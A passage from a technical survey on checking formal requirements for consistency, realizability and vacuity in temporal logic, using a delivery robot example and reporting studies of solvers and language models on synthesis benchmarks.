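To test for rt-inconsistency, Post and colleagues turn each requirement into an automaton with clocks and combine the automata. They then search for a deadlock, a state from which time cannot pass without a violation. They applied this method to requirements that Bosch had already reviewed thoroughly. Post and Hoenicke (2012) extended the sample in *Formalization and Analysis of Real-Time Requirements*, and Langenfeld and colleagues later built a tool for larger sets of requirements.

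| Study | Sets | Requirements per set | Outright contradictions | Timing conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post and colleagues | 6 | 9 to 17 | None | In 3 of the 5 sets the tool could analyse |
| Post and Hoenicke | 16 | 9 to 81 | None in the 14 sets the tool could analyse | In 7 of those 14 |
| Langenfeld and colleagues | 10 | 26 to 701 | One case during the project | 300, spread over 8 sets |

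Outright contradictions were very rare, and Post and Hoenicke guess that manual review had already removed them. The same reviews had missed timing conflicts in half the sets their tool could handle. Most of the flaws in the first study resembled the lamp example.

Repairing some of the sets took up to ten rounds. In each round, Post and Hoenicke believed they had solved the problem, and then the check found another conflict. Without the check, they would presumably have stopped after the first round.

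To handle larger sets, Langenfeld and colleagues tested timed requirements in small groups (pairs, in this project), always together with all the untimed ones. A set with 545 timed requirements has 148,240 pairs, but about nine in ten such checks simplified to "no conflict" before the slow part of the analysis began. Checking only pairs can't reveal a conflict that needs three timed requirements, so the clean result for the largest set doesn't prove that it has no timing conflicts. A set's size didn't predict how many timing conflicts the tool reported. The set with 701 requirements had none, and one with 100 had 109. Of roughly 310 findings of all kinds, Bosch had classified 100 as major issues, even though people had reviewed the requirements several times. The rest concerned requirements that newer ones had replaced, and were awaiting classification.

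Analysing only a subset of the requirements can produce false alarms, because a requirement outside the subset may prevent the conflict. The method in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) therefore tests every apparent conflict against the remaining requirements. If one of them rules out the conflict, the method adds that requirement to the subset and repeats the analysis.

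### Requirements that start out in English

All these checks need formulas, but most requirements begin as prose. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) formalized 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. It produced 117 distinct formal requirements, because different hazards had sometimes led to the same rule. About 70% of the 117 require something either "immediately" or "before" something else. These two forms caused trouble in the aisle, because immediate responses clash when their triggers coincide and ordering rules can form a circle.

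Language models can do some of the translation. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a model translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine, and a solver found them consistent. Each formula describes the machine at one moment, however, so the check could not have found a circular ordering like the self-test's or a clash of deadlines like the lamps'. The solver could also satisfy a requirement by choosing values that never trigger it. For example, one requirement applies when venous pressure is below its lower limit, and another requires the pressure to stay at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. The two are consistent as long as the pressure never falls below the limit, which a real machine cannot always ensure.

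A translation error can create a conflict or hide one. Hall and Eiers therefore had the model translate each requirement five times and used the solver to test whether the versions meant the same thing. The versions differed for 12 of the 64 requirements, for instance over whether a temperature range included its endpoints. After the model reworded those 12 more precisely, its translations agreed. Agreement shows that the model translates a requirement consistently, but the translations may still differ from what the engineer meant.

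*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) combines small language models with an LTL solver. When the translated clauses conflict, the tool shows the engineer the core and also passes it back to the model, which tries to remove the conflict. This helps if the model mistranslated a requirement. If the requirements themselves conflict, an automatic correction could produce consistent formulas that no longer match the requirements, so the engineer should look at the core before accepting the new version.

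Some evidence suggests that language models can help people resolve conflicts as well as find them. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports two small exercises with social, legal and ethical rules for robots, each with four rules to resolve. Working by hand, participants resolved two of the four in each exercise before time ran out. With a language model's help, they resolved all four, in 12.5 minutes and 25 minutes, but it took them four rounds of editing in one exercise and six in the other.

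### Exceptions, priorities and rewrites

A core shows which clauses conflict but not which of them should change. *Consistency Analysis of AUTOSAR Timing Requirements*, which deals with a software standard for cars, has the solver also compute a largest possible set of requirements that can hold together. The engineer then uses both results to revise the requirements. The largest set is a useful hint, but it is chosen by the number of clauses, regardless of their importance. In the example of the fire alarm and the person in the aisle, keeping either clause gives a set of the same size.

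The most direct repair is to add an explicit exception. G((f ∧ ¬h) → m) makes the robot clear the aisle during a fire unless somebody is in it. G((h ∧ ¬f) → ¬m) gives the fire clause priority instead. Either way, readers can see the decision in the specification, and the robot must still satisfy every clause. But ten clauses that all conflict with one another in different circumstances could need 45 exceptions, and each new clause may need one for every existing clause.

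A priority order replaces all those exceptions with one ranking. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed such a ranking, called a rulebook, for self-driving cars in 2019. Each rule gives every trace a score, which is zero if the trace keeps the rule and higher for more serious violations. One trace is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. The ranking may leave some rules unordered. Minimum-violation planning, which Jana Tumova and colleagues developed for robots, also uses priorities to find the plan that breaks the rules least.

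Suppose the aisle robot's rule about people ranks above its rule about fire, and each step that violates a rule adds one to that rule's score. The alarm sounds for ten steps, and a person is in the aisle for the first four. If the robot moves at once, it scores 4 on the higher rule and 0 on the lower. If it stands still throughout, it scores 0 and 10. If it waits for four steps and then moves, it scores 0 and 4, which is the best available result. The exception G((f ∧ ¬h) → m) produces the same behaviour.

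Ranking conceals contradictions. If a planner ranks F m lowest of the three self-test clauses, its best plan is for the robot never to move. This plan breaks F m on every run, and nothing reports an error. Designers who use priorities should still check whether all the clauses can be satisfied together without the ranking, and log how often the system breaks each one. Some organizations may not accept a ranking at all. When Post and Hoenicke asked engineers at Bosch about priorities, the engineers answered that every requirement had to be implemented.

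The self-test clauses need rewriting because they conflict by using "movement" for two different things. The first patch was about driving off with a bad brake, and the second was about warming up the motors. If a new signal c stands for a slow warm-up movement and m is reserved for ordinary driving, the second clause becomes ¬t W (c ∧ ¬t). The robot can then warm up at step 0, test at step 1 and drive at step 2.

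A rewrite of this kind can affect clauses outside the core. G(h → ¬m) used to cover every movement but no longer covers the warm-up, so the robot may roll into a person while it prepares for its self-test. The designers have to add G(h → ¬c) and check every other clause that mentions m. Industrial rewrites can also be extensive. For one Bosch component with ten requirements, Post and colleagues record two deletions, five changes and seven additions, which left only three of the original requirements unchanged. Finding and fixing the conflicts took between half a day and a day per component.

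## Checking that the system can comply whatever its environment does

A solver that checks satisfiability can choose the inputs as well as the outputs, but a robot controls only its outputs. People decide when to request deliveries and when to step into the aisle. Two early attempts at synthesis from temporal specifications ignored this difference and tested only for satisfiability, as Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues mention in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011).

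### Realizability as a game

The realizability check treats the specification as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment sets the inputs r and h, and the system answers with the outputs m and d. Step assumptions limit the environment's moves, and step guarantees limit the system's. A player with no legal move loses. In a play that never ends, the system wins if it meets all its recurring guarantees or if the environment breaks a recurring assumption. A strategy is a rule that picks the outputs from the inputs read so far, and a specification is realizable if some strategy wins every play. The check is useful even if nobody in the aisle is hostile, because a strategy that wins against the worst possible opponent also works with ordinary pedestrians.

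A strategy cannot depend on future inputs, which is why the earlier clause "deliver exactly when a request will arrive at the next step" is satisfiable but unrealizable. The order of moves can also decide whether a specification is realizable. With the patch G(h → ¬m) and the assumption GF ¬h, the aisle robot wins by moving and delivering whenever it reads that the aisle is clear. If it had to set its motors before reading the sensor, the environment could put a person in the aisle at exactly the steps when the robot moves. Any move would then break the patch. If the robot never moved, the aisle would stay clear and the assumption would hold, but the robot would never deliver. The same clauses would therefore be unrealizable, so designers should confirm that the order their tool uses matches the hardware.

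In these games one player always has a winning strategy. If a specification is unrealizable, the environment therefore has a counterstrategy, a way to satisfy its assumptions and still force the system to break a guarantee. For LTL specifications, either player needs only finite memory to win, so a tool can print the strategy or counterstrategy as a finite state machine.

### Two patches that fail only together

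After the first patch, G(h → ¬m), the designers restored realizability by assuming GF ¬h, that the aisle is clear infinitely often. When they run the robot again, it stops for people but sets off at the first clear reading and clips somebody's heel. They respond with a second patch:

- G(h → X ¬m): the robot does not move in the step after a person was in the aisle.

The specification is still satisfiable, since a trace on which nobody enters the aisle can meet every clause. But a person who is in the aisle at every other step now blocks all movement, because the first patch forbids movement while the person is there and the second forbids it in the steps between. The environment still satisfies its assumption, since the aisle is clear infinitely often, yet a delivery requested at the start never happens.

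Either patch alone would have been harmless. The table shows how each combination of patches and assumptions affects the two original guarantees, G(r → F d) and G(d → m).

| Patches | Assumption | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(h → ¬m) | None | Unrealizable | A person can stay for ever. |
| G(h → ¬m) | GF ¬h | Realizable | The robot can deliver whenever the aisle is clear. |
| G(h → X ¬m) | GF ¬h | Realizable | The robot can deliver in the step after each clear step. |
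| Both | GF ¬h | Unrealizable | A person can be present at every other step. |
| Both | GF(¬h ∧ X ¬h) | Realizable | The robot can deliver in the second of two clear steps. |

The strategy in the third row may drive at somebody who has just stepped in, so the second patch cannot replace the first.

Under GF ¬h, the specification with both patches has a single core, made up of both patches and both original guarantees. The table shows that removing either patch makes the specification realizable, and removing either original guarantee still does too, for the reasons given earlier. A designer who looks only at the two patches will see nothing wrong, because a robot that never moves satisfies both.

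The last row repairs the specification by assuming that the aisle is infinitely often clear for two steps in a row. No weaker assumption about h alone would be enough. If an assumption allowed a pattern of people with only finitely many such pairs of steps, the environment could follow that pattern and send a request after the last pair, and the robot could never serve it. By the same reasoning, if later patches lengthen the pause to n steps, the robot needs n + 1 clear steps in a row, infinitely often, so each seemingly small change to its behaviour also requires longer gaps between people. At ten steps a second, a three-second pause requires 31 clear steps.

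In GR(1), a recurring clause can refer only to the current step, so the designers cannot enter GF(¬h ∧ X ¬h) directly. They or the tool must add a helper variable that stores the previous value of h and require that h and the stored value are both false at the same step infinitely often.

### Reading a counterstrategy

For the two patches under GF ¬h, the environment can use this counterstrategy:

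| Step | r (request) | h (person) | Clause that forbids movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | G(h → ¬m) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | G(h → X ¬m), because of the person at step 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | G(h → ¬m) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | G(h → X ¬m), because of the person at step 2 |
| 4 onwards | 0 | As in steps 2 and 3, repeated | As in steps 2 and 3, repeated |

In the part of the table that repeats, h is false at some steps, so the environment satisfies GF ¬h. The robot may not move at any of these repeating steps, so G(d → m) rules out a delivery and the request from step 0 stays open forever. The last column lists both patches, and the explanation also needs both original guarantees, so the table leads to the same four clauses as the core.

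This counterstrategy is a fixed list of inputs that doesn't depend on what the robot does, and the robot would fail even if it had the whole list in advance. In the counterstrategy against the robot that moves before reading its sensor, the person appears only when the robot moves, so the environment has to react to the robot. When every counterstrategy has to react to the system in this way, the system could comply if it had more information or had it sooner, so a better sensor or a different order of moves may fix the problem. A counterstrategy that reacts can also be large, because it needs a response to every output the system might choose. Maoz and Shalom mention a more compact symbolic form that Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert developed in 2017.

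Some counterstrategies last a single step. The satisfiability check missed the clash between the fire-alarm clause, G(f → m), and G(h → ¬m), but in the game the environment can set f and h together at step 0, which leaves the robot no legal output. Assuming GF ¬h does not help, because the robot has already lost by the time the aisle clears. Maoz and Shalom prove more generally that if a specification stays unrealizable after all its recurring guarantees are removed, its recurring assumptions make no difference to realizability. Designers who see a finite counterstrategy should therefore change a guarantee or add an assumption about single steps, such as that f and h never hold together.

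The designers then have to decide whether the environment could behave as the counterstrategy describes. If each step lasts a second, people are very unlikely to keep walking in and out of an aisle at every other step forever, so the stronger assumption seems reasonable. If each step lasts ten milliseconds, a flickering sensor could produce this pattern, so the designers would do better to filter the sensor or rewrite a patch. A later section covers the danger of adding assumptions just to pass the check.

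A hardware example shows how much the choice matters. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) discusses an arbiter that controls two devices' access to a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request, never grant both devices access at once, and grant nothing while a third party has locked the arbiter. A lock that is never released would make it impossible to meet all three requirements, so the specification assumes that nobody ever locks the arbiter.

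If somebody then locks it, the controller's guarantees no longer apply. An earlier automatic repair deleted both the assumption and the guarantee about locking. The resulting specification was realizable but allowed the arbiter to ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues instead weaken the assumption to "the arbiter is unlocked infinitely often", which also restores realizability but keeps all four guarantees. Their method searches for several such repairs and ranks them, because many realizable repairs may fit the same observation and some lose much more of the original specification than others.

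### How a computer finds the winning states

Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that deciding realizability for full LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. An algorithm that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps needs about four billion steps for n = 5 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6, since each increase of one in n squares the number of steps. Known algorithms for satisfiability take only singly exponential time.

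The extra exponential comes from having to make the automaton deterministic. A satisfiability solver can pick any path through the Büchi automaton because it also picks the rest of the trace, but a controller doesn't choose future inputs, so it can't commit to a path that those inputs might rule out. Pnueli and Rosner's method therefore converts the Büchi automaton into a deterministic one. Building the first automaton and converting it can each cause exponential growth. According to Bloem and colleagues, these results gave synthesis a reputation for being hopelessly intractable and discouraged many practitioners from trying it.

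GR(1) avoids both constructions by restricting what people can write. The algorithm works directly on states, where a state records the value of every signal and helper variable. With N states, a straightforward version needs a number of operations that grows with N³, where each operation handles a whole set of states at once. Bloem and colleagues reduce this to N² times the number of recurring assumptions times the number of recurring guarantees, by starting each new calculation from the result of an earlier one. The number of operations is still exponential in the number of signals, because each Boolean signal doubles N, and 20 of them give about a million states. Bloem and colleagues were nevertheless able to synthesize a buffer from IBM and an arbiter for a widely used on-chip bus, which they present as the first realistic industrial examples.

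The algorithm looks for the winning states, those from which the system has a winning strategy. Its basic operation takes a set of states and finds every state from which the system can force the play into that set at the next step, meaning that for each input the environment may choose, some legal output leads there.

Three nested loops use this operation. The outermost loop keeps a set of candidate states, which at first contains every state. For each recurring guarantee, the middle loop builds the set of states from which the system can reach that guarantee. It starts with the states where the guarantee holds and the system can force the play to a candidate next. It then adds states from which the system can force the play into the set built so far. The innermost loop adds states where the system may wait because some recurring assumption is false and the system can ensure that it stays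 false until the play makes progress towards the guarantee. If the wait never ends, the environment has broken that assumption and the system wins anyway.

When the middle loop can add nothing else, the algorithm drops every candidate the loop did not reach and repeats the whole process with the smaller set. It stops when a pass drops no candidates. The specification is realizable if, for every initial input the assumptions permit, the system can choose outputs that put it in a winning state.

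For the aisle robot, the check only needs to distinguish four kinds of state, based on whether the aisle is clear or occupied at the current step and whether a request is still waiting after the robot has responded. The recurring guarantee is that there are infinitely many steps at which no request is waiting, which is equivalent to G(r → F d).

With only the first patch and the assumption GF ¬h, all four kinds of state are winning. The middle loop starts with the two kinds in which no request is waiting. It then adds "occupied, waiting", because the robot may wait while the person is there and can deliver as soon as the person leaves. Finally, it adds "clear, waiting", because at the next step either the aisle is clear and the robot delivers, or the aisle is occupied and the system is in a state already in the set.

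With both patches, the middle loop starts from the same two kinds of state but cannot add "occupied, waiting". When the person leaves, the second patch forbids movement for one step, so the robot ends up in "clear, waiting", which is not in the set. The loop cannot add "clear, waiting" either, because the person may come straight back. Both waiting kinds are therefore removed from the candidates. On the next pass, the two remaining kinds are removed too, because from either one the environment can send a request and a person together, which leads to "occupied, waiting". No winning state is left, so the specification is unrealizable.

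*Performance Heuristics for GR(1) Synthesis and Related Algorithms* (2017) explains why a good starting point saves time. A loop that adds states can start from any set known to lie inside the answer, and a loop that removes states can start from any set known to contain the answer. Reusing results between versions, as described earlier, depends on the same property.

### Narrowing the search to the clauses responsible

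The earlier argument about a single added guarantee extends to any number. If new guarantees make a realizable specification unrealizable, every core contains at least one of them, because a core of only old guarantees would have made the old version unrealizable too.

The proof holds only if the assumptions stay the same or become stronger. If the designers add the second aisle patch and delete GF ¬h in the same edit, a person may again stay forever, so the two original guarantees and the first patch form a core that doesn't include the new patch. The original guarantees and the second patch form another core. Designers can avoid this confusion by changing assumptions and guarantees in separate edits and checking after each one.

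This result lets a tool skip some checks, because any set of guarantees that contains no new one is realizable. If the edit added only one guarantee, the tool can skip half of all subsets and place the new guarantee in the core from the start. If the edit added several, the tool can keep all the old guarantees and try removing each new one in turn, leaving it out if the specification stays unrealizable. For five new guarantees, this takes at most five checks and leaves a minimal group that makes the old version unrealizable. The tool can then keep that group and reduce the set of old guarantees. Maoz and Shalom prove that reducing separate parts of a specification one after another in this way yields a core.

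As before, the newest clause need not be the one to change. If the designers had added the two patches in the opposite order, G(h → ¬m) would have been the newest clause, and every core would have contained it.

Maoz and Shalom's QuickCore finds one core. It builds on delta debugging, a method that Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt devised for shrinking inputs that make a program fail. Delta debugging splits the guarantees into two parts and checks each. If one part is unrealizable on its own, the search continues there. If neither is, the method cuts the list into smaller parts and tries removing them one at a time. QuickCore applies this in an order suited to GR(1):

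- It removes all the recurring guarantees and checks again. If the specification is still unrealizable, the recurring assumptions are irrelevant too and it drops them. Otherwise, it shrinks the recurring guarantees while keeping everything else.
- It shrinks the step guarantees in the same way.
- It computes the winning states once and uses them to test each initial guarantee, since initial clauses do not affect which states are winning.

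For the aisle robot with both patches, removing G(r → F d) makes the specification realizable, so the clause stays. Each of the three step guarantees stays for the same reason.

Recurring guarantees are slow to check, so removing them early makes each later check faster. This probably explains most of QuickCore's advantage over delta debugging alone, because the median number of checks fell by only 11% to 20%, while the time fell much further. On student specifications that took delta debugging between 10 and 100 seconds, QuickCore took about 6% as long, and on slower ones about 1.5%. On hardware specifications in the same two ranges, it took 30% and 20% as long. It was somewhat slower on some specifications that delta debugging handled in under a tenth of a second, where the difference hardly matters.

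The student specifications came from a collection of 227 that third-year undergraduates wrote for ten Lego robots. Forty were unrealizable. The average core had about five guarantees, compared with roughly 25 in a typical specification, so a student with a core had much less to read. But 28 of the 40 had more than one core, 14 had at least five, and four had at least 100.

Punch, the second algorithm, looks for all the cores. It finds one and then checks, for each clause in it, whether the whole specification without that clause is still unrealizable. If the specification becomes realizable, the clause belongs to every core. If it stays unrealizable, the remaining clauses contain at least one core, and Punch searches them in the same way. In the three-floor lift example described earlier, the first core has three guarantees. Removing the guarantee about not moving up makes the whole specification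 realizable, but removing either of the others does not.

So after the first core is found, three more checks show whether repairing any single clause could be enough. Engineers may often want to stop there, because the number of cores can grow exponentially. Punch found every core for 36 of the 40 student specifications within ten minutes, while a simple exhaustive search did so for fewer than half. The faster of Punch's two versions finished only 6 of 30 hardware specifications, which researchers had deliberately made unrealizable and artificially enlarged.

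Helper variables can make a reported core wrong. In one of Maoz and Shalom's examples, a helper variable a starts false, an output b must be true at the first step, and b must always equal a. The two clauses about b conflict only because a starts false, but a tool that searches the guarantees without the definitions of helper variables would report those two clauses alone. Their tool therefore includes the definitions in its search and traces each result back to the line the engineer wrote. They did not test whether engineers find the cores useful, and they do not know whether student specifications resemble professional ones.

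### Solvers and language models in 2025 and 2026

The annual reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, compares tools for full LTL. Its 2025 synthesis track gave each tool an hour and 160 gigabytes of memory for each of 1,586 specifications. The winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297, and SemML solved 1,295. Both solve games built from automata, but SemML uses machine learning to guide its search. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *SemML* that the tool had earlier won the realizability tracks, which another tool, Strix, had dominated for years.

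Two studies from 2026 tried general-purpose language models on the same benchmarks and reached opposite conclusions. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) gave each tool ten minutes per specification on 433 specifications marked as realizable. ltlsynt produced controllers for 396. A model checker, which tests a finished design against its specification, confirmed 354 of these before reaching its own time limit. GPT-5 had one attempt per specification, at a medium reasoning setting, and at best produced 229 controllers that passed the check. Of the remaining attempts, 72 ran out of tokens, 51 contained syntax errors, 40 violated the specification, and 41 timed out in the model checker. Successful runs took an average of 4.6 seconds for ltlsynt and 107 seconds for GPT-5. The study left out unrealizable specifications to avoid confusing the models, so it does not test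 whether language models can detect a bad patch.

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) covers all 1,586 specifications. The researchers told the model to write either a circuit that satisfies the specification or a circuit for the environment that proves it unrealizable. A model checker tested each answer, and if it found a violation, the model received the violating trace and had up to two more attempts. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 1,392 specifications at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 1,193 at the first attempt and 1,355 after repair.

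Several differences between the studies could explain the gap, but the amount of reasoning seems to matter most. GPT-5.5 beat ltlsynt before it received any feedback, but solved only 123 specifications with reasoning switched off. *Natural Synthesis* lists Egolf and colleagues' result as 229 out of 1,586, although they gave GPT-5 only 433 specifications, so that comparison overstates the improvement between the two models. Some of the public benchmarks may have been in the models' training data, but even memorized answers had to pass the model checker.

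More than half of GPT-5.5's first-attempt solutions, 752 of 1,392, were proofs of unrealizability. Designers can rely on these proofs without trusting the language model, because a model checker has confirmed that the counterstrategy works. If nothing the language model produces passes the check, designers still don't know whether the specification is realizable, whereas a conventional solver that finishes always gives a definite answer. The conventional check typically takes a few seconds for GR(1) specifications of the size that students write, so language models add little after a routine patch. They look more useful for specifications that need full LTL and that conventional solvers can't finish checking.

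Results are weaker when the model also has to write the specification. *Natural Synthesis* described 57 difficult specifications in English and had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate the descriptions back into formal specifications. On average over three runs, about 9 translations were provably equivalent to the original and about 9 were provably different. Another 13 had syntax errors, and the equivalence check timed out on the remaining 26.

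## Checking that every clause still has an effect

A specification can be satisfiable and realizable while one of its clauses does nothing. Suppose the aisle robot has a warning light, w. Before its designers thought of making it stop for people, they asked for a warning:

- G((h ∧ m) → w): the light is on whenever the robot moves while a person is in the aisle.

Then they added the patch G(h → ¬m). In a compliant trace, h and m are now never true at the same step, so the warning clause holds whether or not the light comes on. A synthesizer may produce a controller that never switches the light on. The earlier checks don't detect this, because the two clauses don't conflict.

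Derek Beatty and Randal Bryant described this problem in 1994 while verifying a microprocessor, and called it antecedent failure: an "if ... then" clause holds because its "if" part never happens. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa gave a more general definition. A part of a formula has no effect in a system if the system satisfies the formula whatever replaces that part. The system satisfies the formula vacuously if some part of the formula has no effect. In the warning clause, w has no effect. The robot would also satisfy G((h ∧ m) → d) or G((h ∧ m) → ¬w).

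The general definition also covers clauses whose condition does occur. A robot that keeps making deliveries forever, whether or not anyone requests them, satisfies G(r → F d) and would still satisfy it with any other condition in place of r.

### Replacing one part and checking again

Nobody can try every replacement, but Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi showed in 1999 that for a single occurrence of a subformula, it is enough to try the one that makes the formula hardest to satisfy. That replacement depends on the occurrence's polarity, which is positive under an even number of negations and negative under an odd number. In a → b, which is short for ¬a ∨ b, the condition a has negative polarity and the consequence b has positive polarity.

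Ball and Kupferman, in *Vacuity in Testing*, set out the resulting test, which starts from a system that satisfies the formula:

1. Pick one occurrence of a subformula and count the negations above it.
2. Replace the occurrence with false if the number is even, or with true if it is odd, and simplify the result.
3. Check the system against the new, stronger formula.
4. If the system passes, the occurrence had no effect, and the stronger formula is a witness that shows the user why. If the system fails, the counterexample is a run on which the occurrence mattered.

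In the request clause, G(r → F d), replacing r with true gives GF d, "the robot delivers infinitely often", and replacing d with false gives G ¬r, "no request ever arrives". If a model of the robot satisfies G ¬r, somebody probably forgot to connect the model's request button.

The next table applies the test to the warning clause. It assumes a controller that switches the light on only when the robot moves near a person. Before the ban on moving near people, the robot sometimes moved near them and sometimes waited.

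| Replacement | Stronger clause | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| w with false | G ¬(h ∧ m): the robot never moves while a person is in the aisle | Fails | Passes |
| h with true | G(m → w): the light is on whenever the robot moves | Fails | Fails |
| m with true | G(h → w): the light is on whenever a person is in the aisle | Fails | Fails |

The witness in the first row means the same as the ban, so the designers can see which patch caused the vacuity.

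Some current tools use a simpler version. In Certora's software for verifying smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), a rule sets up a situation, runs some code and asserts something about the outcome. *Checking Specifications*, part of the Certora manual, describes a check that appends "assert false" to each rule. That assertion should fail. If the rule passes, no run reaches the assertion, so the rule's original assertions proved nothing.

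In Certora's example, a specification assumes something about the balance of account 0, but the contract rejects any query for that balance, so no starting state is possible. The check amounts to replacing the consequence with false. It finds conditions that never occur, but not conditions that occur and have no effect. Certora notes that real cases often come from combinations of requirements, and warns that the check is a poor measure of how much of a program the rules cover.

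Designers who check each patch by replaying old traces can also run the test on those traces. If nobody enters the aisle in any of them, the traces satisfy G(h → ¬m), but they would also satisfy G(h → false). Ball and Kupferman call this weak vacuity. Either nobody ever enters the aisle in the whole system, which they call strong vacuity, or the designers need more tests. The check takes polynomial time for single occurrences of a subformula.

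### Parts that occur more than once

Replacing a subformula with true and false is not a reliable test of whether it has an effect when it has both positive and negative occurrences. For example, G(m → X m) means "once the robot moves, it keeps moving". Replacing both occurrences of m with true gives a formula that always holds, and so does replacing both with false. The test would therefore wrongly indicate that m has no effect, even though a robot that starts and then stops violates the clause.

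Armoni, Fix and colleagues, mostly from Intel, solved this in their 2003 paper *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* by replacing the subformula with a new signal x that may take any value at any step. The subformula has no effect if the system satisfies the new formula for every behaviour of x. For G(m → X m), the new formula fails when x is true at one step and false at the next, so m has an effect. A model checker needs only one extra variable to run this test.

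Armoni and colleagues considered two other definitions. One allows only LTL formulas as replacements. The other requires x to take the same value whenever the system returns to the same state. Adding an unrelated signal to the model can change the result under either definition, and extending the specification language can also change it under the first. Letting x vary freely along each trace avoids both problems. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) found that this solution does not carry over to logics that describe trees of possible futures, and proposed another definition for them. All the definitions that Armoni and colleagues compare agree when every occurrence has the same polarity, as in most clauses about the aisle robot.

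A thorough tool has to test each occurrence of a subformula separately, as well as all its occurrences together. In G(p → p), replacing both occurrences of p with the same formula has no effect, because every formula implies itself, but replacing only one can make the formula fail. In w ∧ G(f → w), "the light is on at the start and whenever the fire alarm sounds", the second w has no effect if the alarm never sounds, but replacing both occurrences makes the formula fail because of the first.

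To limit the number of checks, the tool at Intel starts with the largest subformulas and works down. If a subformula has no effect, the tool skips the parts inside it, since they can't have one either. This takes at most about twice as many checks as testing the individual signals alone, and it gives more readable witnesses. The tool can also skip some checks based on the formula's structure. For example, if a conjunction has positive polarity, replacing either half with false makes the whole conjunction false, so one check covers both halves.

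### Vacuity in every possible system

Designers who are still writing a specification may not have a system to check it against. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, 2008) addresses this case. A specification φ is inherently vacuous if it contains a subformula ψ such that φ is equivalent to ∀x φ[ψ ← x], which replaces ψ with a free signal x and requires the formula to hold for every behaviour of x.

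That version always implies φ, because x could behave exactly like ψ, so a tool only has to check the other direction. It uses a satisfiability solver to look for a trace that satisfies φ but violates φ[ψ ← x] for some behaviour of x. If no such trace exists, ψ is vacuous. For the warning light, the trace would have to satisfy G(h → ¬m) and violate G((h ∧ m) → x). A violation requires a step at which h and m are both true, but G(h → ¬m) rules out every such step, so w is vacuous. Like the satisfiability check, this test needs only polynomial memory.

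Under a second definition, a specification is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously, even if the part that has no effect differs between systems. Fisman and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose that for each part of a specification, there were a compliant system in which that part mattered. Then a system that chooses at the start which of these systems to imitate would also comply, and every part would matter in it. So if every compliant system satisfies the specification vacuously, at least one part has no effect in any of them.

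This replacement test doesn't find every clause that could go. The earlier clause G(h → ¬d), for example, is redundant, but no part of it passes the replacement test. To find it, a tool has to delete the whole clause and ask whether the remaining ones still imply it. Fisman and colleagues treat this as a mutation in the opposite direction, which weakens the specification instead of strengthening it. The two tests complement each other:

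| Clauses | Deleting a whole clause | Replacing a part |
|---|---|---|
| G((h ∧ m) → w), G(h → ¬m) | Finds the warning clause | Finds w |
| G(h → ¬d), G(d → m), G(h → ¬m) | Finds G(h → ¬d) | Finds nothing |
| G(r → F d), G(¬r → F d) | Finds nothing | Finds r |

The last row could arise if one engineer writes the rule for requests and another wants the robot to keep delivering routine stock when there are no requests. Neither clause implies the other, but together they mean GF d, so requests make no difference. Fisman and colleagues expect this kind of vacuity when several people write different parts of a specification and nobody notices how the parts are related.

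Some parts of a specification are vacuous only because the system must act before it sees the environment's next move. For example, G(d ∨ X r) requires that at every step, the robot delivers or a request arrives at the next step. Some traces satisfy this without a delivery at every step. But a robot can't know whether a request is coming, so it can guarantee the clause only by delivering at every step, and X r has no effect in any robot that complies. Detecting such cases is as hard as checking realizability.

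A specification can pass all these tests and the synthesized controller can still satisfy it vacuously. Before the ban, the warning clause was not inherently vacuous, because a robot could move near people with its light on. But the synthesizer could still produce a robot that always stopped for people and never used the light. *Vacuity in synthesis* describes a method that searches for a controller that is as non-vacuous as possible, since some non-vacuous controllers show more of the interesting behaviour than others.

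### Finding the clauses that cause a vacuity

*Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) adapts these ideas to GR(1), the fragment of LTL that most of the synthesis tools described earlier use. The method checks for clauses and variable values that have no effect. For example, if a robot's speed could be "stop", "slow" or "fast", but other clauses ruled out "fast", removing that value would simplify the specification. Maoz and Shalom tested the method on specifications from earlier research and found that vacuities were common, that the tool could detect them efficiently, and that removing them sometimes cut synthesis time significantly.

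They also introduced the vacuity core, which shows where a vacuity comes from. For a redundant clause, the core is a minimal set of other clauses that implies it. Deleting the other clauses one at a time, as in the search for contradictory clauses, finds such a set. The core for the warning clause is G(h → ¬m) alone, while the core for G(h → ¬d) contains G(h → ¬m) and G(d → m).

Designers can also use a core to decide when to recheck a redundant clause. If somebody weakens or deletes a clause in the core, the redundant clause may start to constrain the robot again, unless another core still implies it.

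Suppose the designers later decide that clearing the aisle in a fire matters more than stopping for people, and relax the ban to G((h ∧ ¬f) → ¬m). The robot may now move near people while the alarm sounds, and the warning clause requires the light to be on at exactly those steps. If the designers had deleted the clause because it was redundant, the robot could drive past people in a fire without warning, and no check would detect the problem. If they had kept it, the new controller would have to use a light that previous versions may never have switched on, so they should test the light as well as the formula.

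### What studies have found

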